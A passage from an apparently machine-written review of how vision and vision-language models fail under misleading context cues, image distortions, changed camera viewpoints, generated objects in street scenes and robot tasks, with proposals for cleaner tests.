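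where the *shift* is the share of questions in the new setting for which the cue is misleading. A detector estimates this share from the new images, which don't need labels.

Suppose model A has an error rate of 10% and a reliance of 30 points, while model B has an error rate of 15% and a reliance of 5 points.

| Share of questions with a misleading cue | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 15 |
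| 20% | 16 | 16 |
| 50% | 25 | 17.5 |

A is the better choice as long as the cue is misleading in fewer than a fifth of the questions. Reviewers of ObjectNet objected that using the link between objects and places can be sensible. This comparison shows that it can be, if the link holds often enough where the model will be used.

In one test by Mohammad and Younis, the images contained text saying that a visible object was not there. Choosing the model with the highest confidence gave a result more than 40 points worse than the best model's, while choosing by their score gave a result within 3 points of the best. Their estimate of the shift may be a weak point, because a detector that itself depends on the background could misjudge how often the background is misleading.

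### Changes of viewpoint

The evidence on viewpoint is less direct. Saxena and colleagues altered the images of MMBench and MMMU-Pro in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths, and measured how much accuracy fell. Flipping the images vertically lowered the accuracy of nine vision-language models on MMBench by an average of 10.3 points, and mirroring them lowered it by 6.9. Strong elastic distortion, which bends an image as if it were printed on rubber, lowered it by about 25 points.

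Of the 42 other changes, only elastic distortion, zoom blur and a resampling change lowered scores more at full strength than the vertical flip did. Strong rotation, shearing and perspective distortion therefore each lowered scores by less than 10.3 points on average. Some changes that people notice easily did almost no harm. Strong JPEG compression, for example, lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point.

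Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". But part of the drop in scores after a flip may come from the test itself. The questions and correct answers stayed the same, so if a question asked which object was on the left, a correct answer for the mirrored image would be marked wrong. Flips also make text hard to read.

More importantly, none of these changes moves the camera. ObjectNet's photographs and the rendered objects are difficult because a new viewpoint can reveal a chair's underside or hide its legs, which bending or tilting a flat photograph can't do. *Rotated, but How Far?* comes closer, but it tests whether models can judge how far an object has turned, which is a different skill from recognising it.

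A direct test would be to show a model the same scene from several camera positions and ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on the position, such as whether there is a kettle on the table. The test would need random positions as well as ones chosen because a model failed. Until models have been compared this way, the claim that viewpoint causes failures has much less support for question-answering models than for classifiers.

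### Driving and robots

In street scenes, an object's location can affect detection more than its type does. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tests Grounding DINO on photographs of roads to which an image generator has added objects. The detector's misses clustered in certain parts of the image. They still clustered when the generator always drew a robot, so differences between kinds of object can't explain the pattern. No scene seemed hardest overall, because scenes with many misses in one place had other places where the detector usually found the object.

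Other factors can change with an object's location in a photograph, though. An object farther up the road usually appears smaller, and it may stand against different surroundings and in different light. The generator may also draw it less clearly in some places. One could check whether size and drawing quality matter by drawing the object once and pasting that version everywhere at the same size. The camera doesn't move in this test either, so the test doesn't measure the effect of viewpoint.

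A missed object in a photograph is also not the same as a driving error, because a car's camera records many images per second and a detector that misses an object in one may find it in the next. But if misses depend on the object's location, they could persist over several images.

Saxena and colleagues warn that robots built on vision-language models inherit their weaknesses. This is plausible, but their experiments did not include a robot. A controlled test would keep the robot, task and objects the same and change only the background or the camera position. As a control, the robot would also repeat the task in the original setting, since a robot doesn't succeed every time even when nothing changes.

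Such tests need many attempts. If a robot succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts with the camera in its usual place and in 30 of 50 after someone moved the camera, its success rate would have fallen by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The researchers could be fairly confident that moving the camera reduced the success rate, but they couldn't tell whether the effect was slight or severe.
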